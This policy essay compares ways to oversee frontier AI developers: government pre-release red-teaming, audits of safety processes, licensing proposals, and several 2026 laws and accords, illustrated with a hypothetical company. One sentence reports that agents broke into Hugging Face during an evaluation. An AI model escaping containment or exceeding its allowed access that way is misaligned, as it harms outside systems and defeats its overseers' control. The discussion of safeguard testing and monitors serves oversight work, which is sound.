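The testers run the model with its safeguards off to measure what it can do. If the model is no help even then, the testers can move on, because bypassing the safeguards would not make it dangerous in this respect. Here, the volunteers with the model do much better than those without it. This shows how much help someone could get by stealing the weights, or an employee could get by using an unfiltered copy. The testers then turn the safeguards on and attack the complete system to find out how much help a determined customer could get.

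One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the body has to judge whether that is good enough. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, so that *p* is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If Larkfield closes an account after five suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 5 percent, at least until the attacker opens another account. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The body should therefore judge how likely a determined person is to get dangerous help from the whole system, and treat the refusal rate as only part of that judgment.

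The testers send Larkfield a full report, including the attacks that worked, so that its engineers can defend against them. The public version gives the methods, the scores and the judgment but leaves out the attacks.

If the law only allows the testing body to publish its findings, its work is now finished. A body with binding power can also refuse the launch or attach conditions to it. In this case it requires limits on repeated attempts and checks on new accounts, runs the attacks again with those measures in place, and approves that configuration. It also lists the changes that would require another test, such as a new tool or a looser filter.

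### The bodies that test now

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models. Ritchie points out that it can't compel a company to cooperate or act on a serious risk if it finds one. For example, the institute examined the dangerous capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic decided who could use the model, and the British government had no formal say.

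Testers can also lose voluntary access for reasons unrelated to the developer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and promised stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the promises contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

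The following month, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists statutory access to models and the power to stop among the gaps in regulation. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for independent experts to assess how well companies manage their risks. IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) that he offered the institute's help in evaluating their models, though developers can decline such an offer.

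The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Hatheway, by May 2026 it had voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It can't block a release either. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research. If so, it can influence developers only by persuading them privately.

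President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not give CAISI more power. It requires federal agencies, within 60 days, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners.

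The order requires nothing of developers, and it states that this part of the text doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Its testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control.

The White House finalized the framework in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the government had not published the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether failing has any consequence.

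Federal oversight was still largely voluntary in late November, according to a summary of Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the emerging rules. Congress was considering bills for compulsory evaluation and shutdown powers but had passed none. New York was setting up its own testing body at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the body will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help a new state office review developers' safety frameworks.

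### Proposals for compulsory testing

OpenAI's blueprint, dated the same day as the executive order, would require developers of the most capable models to let CAISI evaluate each one before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and could recommend changes. Developers would publish the findings and their response. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

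Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She objects that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission works more like a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule than like a gate. She thinks publicity before a release and legal liability after it could be enough for most risks. They are weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit does not undo the damage.

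Her criticism of the deadline is even stronger. Under OpenAI's rule, the requirement on developers is weakest when testers are busiest. She suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or replacing the automatic permission with a limited extension. The extension seems safer, since budgets can shrink after a law passes.

The same gap appears in a bill that is otherwise much stricter. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that the government could extend by 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. But if the government missed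 its deadline, the developer could release the model.

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed something much closer to the trustee model in its strong form. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the UK institute into a statutory regulator with three kinds of license:

- A training license for developers that plan to use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model.
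- A compute license for data centers and cloud services that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, reaching the training threshold would take about three years, so the license would cover facilities far smaller than the ones frontier developers use.
- An application license for businesses that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they don't significantly increase its capabilities.

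A board would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. Some capabilities would be illegal in models of any size, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and improving other AI systems. The ban on improving other AI systems would affect work already under way, since OpenAI's blueprint reports early signs that AI is accelerating AI development.

Even this regulator could not rely on tests alone. It would license training before there was a finished model to test, so it would have to judge the plans applicants submitted for managing the risks. Its reach would also be limited. Britain could refuse to admit an American model, but Ritchie concedes that a virus made with the model's help would not stop at the border.

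### Staff, delay and overreach

The practical objection to public testing is that governments can't hire enough qualified testers. According to the Associated Press, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, where the pay is better. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and temporary government posts for AI researchers. Khan replies that faster hiring doesn't close the pay gap, and that a tester who comes from a developer, or hopes to work for one, has a conflict of interest.

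Few developers would need oversight. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States and thinks government testers might be quicker to organize, and more independent, than a new industry of private assessors. If each laboratory released six covered versions a year and every test took 30 days, a government body would have two or three tests running at a time, on average. That seems manageable on roughly $100 million a year, the budget Khan thinks a draft House bill implies. But launches cluster because rivals respond to one another, so a body staffed for the average month would fall behind in the busiest months, when developers have the strongest reasons to rush.

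Delay is also a drawback. Before Trump signed the order, the length of the government's access was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days.

However, a test doesn't have to delay release by its full length. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and outside testers could do much of their work during such a period if they had access from the start. They would still need to repeat the important tests on the final version. If a model has hacking abilities, a delay can also give trusted partners time to fix security weaknesses before attackers get the model.

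The remaining delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose the delay costs society $80 million per release, and one release in twenty is dangerous. Testing all twenty then costs $1.6 billion in delay. Even if the test were certain to catch the dangerous model, that model would have to threaten more than $1.6 billion in expected harm to justify the delay. A model that could help start a pandemic easily exceeds that threshold, but one that sometimes gives bad tax advice doesn't. This is a good reason to limit compulsory testing to a few models and a few severe risks, as OpenAI and Anthropic both propose.

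The objection about state power is harder to answer. A government that can stop a release could punish a company that criticizes it or favor one that supports it. The Associated Press reports that critics already worry that political pressure might change or mute CAISI's findings. Companies also have interests here. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's call for blocking powers would bring accusations that it wanted strict rules to protect its dominance.

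Refusing to give the government a legal power to intervene doesn't necessarily keep it from doing so. Ritchie says the US government blocked non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and Britain had no recourse. A law that states when the government may intervene and lets developers challenge its decisions could leave less room for arbitrary action than no such law.

Anthropic suggests several such limits. The agency might have to ask a court for penalties or a ban, with a faster route in emergencies. It might have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. It might also have to wait for a specific violation, such as an independent evaluator's finding that the danger was significant, rather than act on its own view of the risk.

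The last limit would shift the judgment from the agency to the evaluator. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency could eventually do the evaluator's job. If that agency also enforced the rules, the limit would barely constrain it, because the agency could write the finding it needed. Having separate public bodies for testing and enforcement would avoid this.

Another reason Ritchie wants a separate regulator is that developers may tell the UK institute less if it can use what they say against them. He would also restrict what the two bodies share. ControlAI's plan would combine them. Its regulator might gain a legal right to access the model, but its testers would still want Larkfield's engineers to tell them candidly where to look.

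## The case for auditing developers' safety processes

A public laboratory can attack Larkfield's product for a month without learning who inside the company uses the unfiltered version, or for what. When Larkfield builds its next model, the laboratory has to start again. Supporters of the orchestrator model would rather examine how Larkfield makes decisions, because the same committee, deadlines and approval rules affect every model it builds. Food plants and chemical factories have worked under similar process-based rules for decades, and research suggests when such rules suit an industry.

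### Rules for planning, acting and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A rule that prescribes a technology applies when the firm acts, and a performance standard applies to its output. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and choose its own controls.

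Meat inspection in the United States shows why a government might want to audit safety processes. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that doesn't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they could control them, and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. A plant that misses a limit must fix the cause and keep the affected meat off the market. Inspectors can read a plant's plan and records, and can still take their own samples.

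Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes most sense when outputs are hard to measure and firms differ widely. If a government can easily measure the harm, or a close proxy for it, a performance standard works well. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can find a good control once and prescribe it to everyone. When neither is true, firms know much more than the regulator about how to reduce the risk, so it makes sense to have them do the planning. But this helps only if firms also have a reason to plan in the public's interest.

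### How well frontier AI fits

The output that matters most in frontier AI is a catastrophe, and a regulator can't wait for catastrophes to happen so it can count them. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem with chemical accidents, which are rare and which no laboratory test can predict. An AI regulator can measure proxies, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack. That failure rate is a fairly direct measure of how much help a malicious customer could get, but a poor measure of whether a thief could copy the weights or whether anyone would notice an employee misusing an internal model. Frontier AI therefore meets the first condition better for risks inside the company than for misuse of the finished product.

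Frontier AI meets the second condition because its methods change, even though its companies are much alike. Khan counted roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, and they train similar models by similar methods, whereas food processors range from slaughterhouses to juice makers. But Coglianese and Lazer also count an industry as varied if its technology keeps changing. A filter designed for a chatbot, for example, may do little to control an agent that writes and runs its own code.

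With only five developers to oversee, a regulator could also read every safety framework closely before it took effect. A regulator that oversees thousands of sites can't approve every plan in advance. American regulators check fish processors' plans only after the processors have adopted them, while their better-funded Canadian counterparts approve the plans first.

### Making a firm keep its plan

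A developer can write an excellent plan and then ignore it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy called enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes rules for its own circumstances and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The agency can then punish the firm for breaking the rules it approved. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, similarly describe the government under management-based regulation as a "meta-regulator" that directs organizations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately. Coglianese has since argued for management-based regulation of AI.

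How much the government must enforce depends on what the firm would do anyway. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm pays a cost *C* to make a plan and only then learns *M*, its own net gain from carrying the plan out. Without any penalties, it makes a plan if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and carries it out if *M* turns out to be positive. If the firm expects to lose *P* in penalties for leaving the plan on the shelf, it carries the plan out whenever

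*M* > −*P*

Say Larkfield's planners recommend a monitor for long conversations. It would cost $30 million in computing and lost customers, and reduce the expected cost of lawsuits by $10 million. Its net value to the company, *M*, is −$20 million, so a self-interested Larkfield builds it only if the expected penalty for not doing so exceeds $20 million. If there is a one in four chance that anyone will notice the monitor is missing, the fine has to exceed $80 million.

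Requiring companies only to plan is enough when planning identifies measures that pay for themselves. A Massachusetts law relies on this by making firms look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals without making them adopt what they find. Many AI safeguards won't pay for themselves, because most of the harm they prevent would fall on people outside the company. An overseer therefore has to check both that a developer planned properly and that it carried out its plan.

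### Reaching the whole company

A test before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation. Auditors visiting in June could have asked who checked the containment and who had the authority to stop a run, though their questions might not have prevented the attack.

Auditors can also follow a company from one model to the next. In June 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who both later contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued for regulating the developer instead of the model. A rule for models has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, and a developer may have dozens of versions, including research copies, previews for partners and custom builds for large customers. Regulating the developer covers them all, even unannounced ones. But someone must then decide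 which developers to cover, and a threshold based on company size would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Few people can test frontier models, and supporters also expect audits to need fewer of them, since auditors can check a sample of Larkfield's tests instead of repeating them all. If five developers each released six covered versions a year, a testing body would have to run thirty tests, while an audit office would conduct five annual audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. By that estimate, five audits would cost at least $5 million, half of what CAISI, the American testing body, receives in a year.

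However, auditing reduces the need for experts less than it seems to. The proposed audits last for months and include attacks on the safeguards, so the auditors still need skilled testers. An audit by people who couldn't follow the developer's technical work would need fewer experts, but it would also be much less useful.

### What Frontier AI Auditing proposes

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

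- Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks.
- Unintended behavior, from deleting important files to escaping human control.
- Failures of information security, such as theft of the weights.
- Harm that arises from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

They leave out broader changes such as the loss of jobs, because it is hard to trace these to one company's actions.

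For each kind of risk, auditors would examine the models and systems, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. If Larkfield owns enough chips for three large training runs and its records account for only two, the auditors would know to ask about the remaining capacity.

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks when outsiders see this much. Companies planning a merger have the same worry, so they let a small "clean team" read confidential files under strict conditions. AI auditors could work under similar conditions, at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops. If a developer refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

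The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because not every audit needs the same depth. A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so auditors could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. They query several versions of one system, read some internal documents and interview key staff. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
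| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. They see part of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs and records of decisions, and interview staff across the company. | Sloppy work; broken rules in the areas they examine; a flattering selection of test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. They have full access to the models and may examine any system or decision. | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
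| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records, check the hardware and make unannounced inspections. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

AAL-1 is mostly a model evaluation with some document review. Its conclusions cover little of the rest of the company, and auditors largely rely on the company's own account of how it works. Substantial process auditing, which checks whether people follow the rules, begins at AAL-2.

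Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought auditors could already carry out AAL-1 and might be ready for AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if people soon invested heavily in the methods. They intended AAL-4 for situations where trusting the developer would be too risky, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

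How often auditors check something also depends on how fast it changes. A company's safety culture changes slowly, so auditors might examine it once or twice a year. A new release or a serious accident would trigger a separate review. Settings that change daily, such as filters, need automatic monitoring.

### From claim to finding at Larkfield

Larkfield's framework allows only approved researchers to use the version of its model without safeguards, and requires the security team to review their activity every week. An audit firm has several months to check whether Larkfield follows these rules, with roughly AAL-2 access.

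The auditors first break the claim into parts that could be false. Larkfield must have a list of approved researchers, and nobody else should be able to open the model. The computer system must record what the researchers do, and someone must read those records every week and act on anything suspicious.

Next, the auditors look for evidence that doesn't depend on what Larkfield says about itself. Its list of approved researchers contains 40 names, but the auditors take the access settings directly from the computer system and find that 63 accounts can open the model.

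To check the weekly reviews, they choose 12 of the past 52 weeks at random and ask for the reviewers' notes. If *k* of *N* weeks have no review and the auditors examine *n* weeks, the chance that they miss every gap is

C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If reviewers skipped five weeks, the auditors have a 25 percent chance of missing all five. They improve their odds by also examining the weeks before each launch, when the staff were busiest, and find that nobody reviewed anything in two of them. One reviewer tells them that her manager had moved her to launch work. The auditors confirm this in the staffing records, since she might have misremembered or had a grudge.

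Larkfield then gets a chance to correct factual errors. It shows that 20 of the 23 extra accounts belong to automated testing programs. The other three belong to people who left the research team months earlier and kept their access.

In the finding, the auditors state which rule Larkfield broke and explain why. Three people could use the unfiltered model without approval because nobody removes access when staff change teams. The security team missed two reviews because managers can reassign its members before a launch. The auditors recommend removing access automatically and protecting the reviewers' time. They also say that they relied on samples and cannot rule out another copy of the model on computers Larkfield didn't disclose.

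One of the auditors is more worried that a researcher with bad intentions could get everything he needed from the unfiltered model in an afternoon. A weekly review would then come too late, even if nobody ever skipped one. Larkfield's framework doesn't require anything faster, so the auditors can report this as a failure only if they are checking Larkfield against more than its own rules.

### Illinois and the White House accord

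In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and New York had already required developers to publish safety frameworks. The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and internal use. It deals only with catastrophic risks, a much narrower scope than Brundage and colleagues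 propose. The act defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident.

The audit requirement starts on the same day. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises. The audit clause does not require the auditor to test a model, but the report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

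The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and may redact trade secrets and security details. The state also receives the redacted copy, so its officials may know less about the developer than the auditor does.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual revenue. It is also far less than the $20 million Larkfield would save by leaving out the monitor. An unfavorable report could still cost a developer more than the fine if its customers or insurers read it.

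The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no penalties. President Trump signed the single page on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

1. Set up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
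2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing independently.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive the reports.

This is an audit of processes because the outsider assesses the controls, not the model. It also covers training, which many release tests don't. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method.

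The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organizations are the kind of work the third commitment describes, but a company could also meet its terms with much less extensive work.

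### Who sets the bar

An obvious objection is that Larkfield can pass its audit by promising very little. If its framework calls for weekly reviews and the reviews happen every week, Larkfield has complied, even if someone could easily misuse the model between reviews. The Illinois act is open to this objection because it mostly requires developers to describe their approach to each topic, without saying how good the approach must be. Under the accord, outsiders assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

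Enforcement can make the problem worse. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the government forces firms to carry out plans they made voluntarily, firms may stop planning or hide the options that would cost them money. A developer that expects an audit has a similar reason to make its commitments vaguer, for example by replacing "every week" with "regularly".

Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Larkfield weakens its review rule, journalists and rivals can see the change. This helps only if the original rule was worth keeping and someone with influence over Larkfield cares that it changed.

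It would be better to use the outside standards that Brundage and colleagues call for, such as the law and the industry's best practices, and to let auditors choose their own criteria where necessary. But for now, much of the best practice comes from the developers themselves, and the companies that signed the accord are to set its standards at their meetings.

Ayres and Braithwaite's version of enforced self-regulation offers more protection because a public agency must approve the firm's rules. Illinois requires developers to write and follow rules but does not require that approval. The state could add it fairly easily because the act covers so few developers. It could also set a minimum result, as the Department of Agriculture does when it limits *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in meat from plants that already have safety plans. Coglianese and Lazer caution that very detailed requirements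 remove the flexibility that made this kind of regulation attractive.

The objection therefore holds against an audit that only checks whether a developer keeps its own promises, but an approval process or an outside standard can address it. Either would give the public body part of a trustee's job, because the body would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. At Larkfield, it would have to judge whether a weekly review is often enough, but it wouldn't have to rule on every release.

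## The case for combining the two

Testing and auditing overlap. An auditor who asks whether a weekly review is frequent enough is judging risk, and ControlAI's trustee would have to read developers' plans before there was a model to test. Several people who have designed an overseer in detail therefore want it to do both. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for both because a test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing about it, while an inspection can show that the developer never ran the test.

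The findings from each kind of check can also guide the other. At Larkfield, auditors found that three former researchers could still open the unfiltered model. Testers who knew this would measure how much that model could help one person working alone. When testers broke Larkfield's safeguards with a long conversation, auditors could have asked why the company had never tested long conversations and whether its next model would have the same weakness.

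Testing models and auditing safety processes should together catch more dangerous releases than either would alone, though the gain may be smaller than it seems. Suppose tests miss 40 percent of dangerous releases and audits also miss 40 percent. If the misses are independent, both checks miss only 16 percent. But if a developer hides a model, the testers can't test it and the auditors have no records of it to read, so the second check adds nothing.

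Four designs combine the two. They differ over who sets the standards, who tests, who audits and who can punish.

### Competing private verifiers

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the oldest of the four in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) presents it as a solution to two problems: legislators can't turn a demand for safety into technical requirements quickly enough, and the industry standards bodies that can are unelected. That hardly mattered when nineteenth-century engineers wrote standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed that riverboat boilers shouldn't explode. But people writing an AI standard may have to decide what counts as discrimination, a question that elsewhere goes to regulators, judges and juries.

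Hadfield and Clark propose dividing oversight between the government and private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, either as a number or as a principle such as a reasonably low rate of accidents. Private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits, would compete to find the best way of achieving it. Each would need a government license and would keep it only by showing that its approach works. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. That regulator could write rules, monitor the developer and penalize violations. Private regulators would also take over from developers some of the work of attacking models to find their weaknesses.

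The state might decide, for example, that Larkfield's product must not bring a novice closer to a biological weapon than a search engine would. One private regulator might test this with volunteers before release, and another might use its own AI tools to monitor samples of real conversations. Larkfield would choose between them based on their prices and methods. Americans now usually call such a regulator an independent verification organization, or IVO.

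Licensing private regulators by their results works well if failures happen often enough to count. A government can compare two regulators of self-driving cars by how often their clients' cars crash, but pandemics are too rare to compare regulators of biological risk this way. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to check whether the private regulators' tests were valid, so two sets of experts would do the same work. The government could reduce this duplication by repeating only a random sample of tests. But it would still need people who can test frontier models, and the shortage of such people in government is a large part of the reason for using private firms.

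In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a system with voluntary participation. A public commission would license private bodies, which would write their own standards and audit each member once a year. The commission would check whether a body is technically able to do this but would not have broad power to make rules, so the government would have less say over the standards than under Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

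In return for joining, a developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also remains liable for what it does with its own models. For example, if an experimental model escaped from Larkfield's servers and defrauded people, the victims could still sue Larkfield.

Private bodies could attract members by being lenient, so Ball proposes a collective punishment. If a body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified loses its protection. Suppose a lenient body saves Larkfield *d* a year compared with a strict one but adds *q* to the yearly chance of revocation, and Larkfield's protection is worth *L*. Larkfield does better with the lenient body whenever

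*d* > *qL*

If a lenient body would save Larkfield $15 million and the protection is worth $60 million, Larkfield will choose the strict body only if the lenient one raises the chance of revocation by more than 25 percentage points. A developer would expect that only if the commission were very alert and quite ruthless.

Thomas points out that members of a small body put little pressure on one another, and Ball's plan allows such bodies for niche products. If one body instead certified all five frontier developers, the commission would hesitate to strip the whole industry of its protection because of one member's lapse.

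### What California enacted

California came close to trying something like Ball's plan. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The earlier bill would have created a state commission to license IVOs. According to Thomas, developers that passed an IVO's checks could have gained some protection from liability. A California Assembly analysis also mentions an "advanced safety standard" that IVOs could have used in their assessments.

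Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. It contains no commission, no advanced standard and no shield from lawsuits. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognizing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, employs competent people and is independent of the companies it assesses. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify standards.

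The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone sues Larkfield over harm from its model, the court may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant evidence, but it isn't conclusive. That gives Larkfield some reason to pay for an audit, though far less than Ball's safe harbor would.

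Newsom also signed a law regulating AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers checks of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether Larkfield followed its framework would probably count.

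The auditor must report whether the developer followed its internal safety rules, suggest fixes where appropriate, and list anything within its scope that it couldn't assess. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The law doesn't give the agency any new power over the developer.

California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require any developer to use one, whereas Illinois has made annual audits compulsory from 2028 but requires much less of the auditor. California may go further. In October, Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that an expert group appointed by Governor Newsom would advise him in November on defining an adequate audit and requiring embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access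 close to an employee's. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### An industry body under a public supervisor

The second design copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to it because they can't trade securities without joining. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves its rules. As Thomas explains, minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

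Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes how it would work under Google's plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to go through the process before releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, for a regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

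In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) works out details these plans leave open. The body's technical staff would draft the standards, its board would adopt them, and a public supervisor would have to approve them. The supervisor could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat would keep the body working, because developers would rather draft the rules themselves.

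A separate enforcement staff would audit each developer's practices, from its choice of training data to its monitoring after release. Every model, including those used only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions. The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors.

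The main attraction is that the same rules would bind every rival. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on safety standards, but Congress could exempt this body, as it has exempted FINRA. Larkfield would then lose less business by testing for another month, because its competitors would have to do the same. The ten overspending ministers would benefit from the same kind of agreement. AI developers might still agree on rules that neglect everyone else's interests, though, so much depends on whether the independent governors and the supervisor represent the public.

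Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the body had certified the American version. The supervisor would keep a register of models with published weights that had passed. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still download an unregistered model, but he expects the rules to cover most business use.

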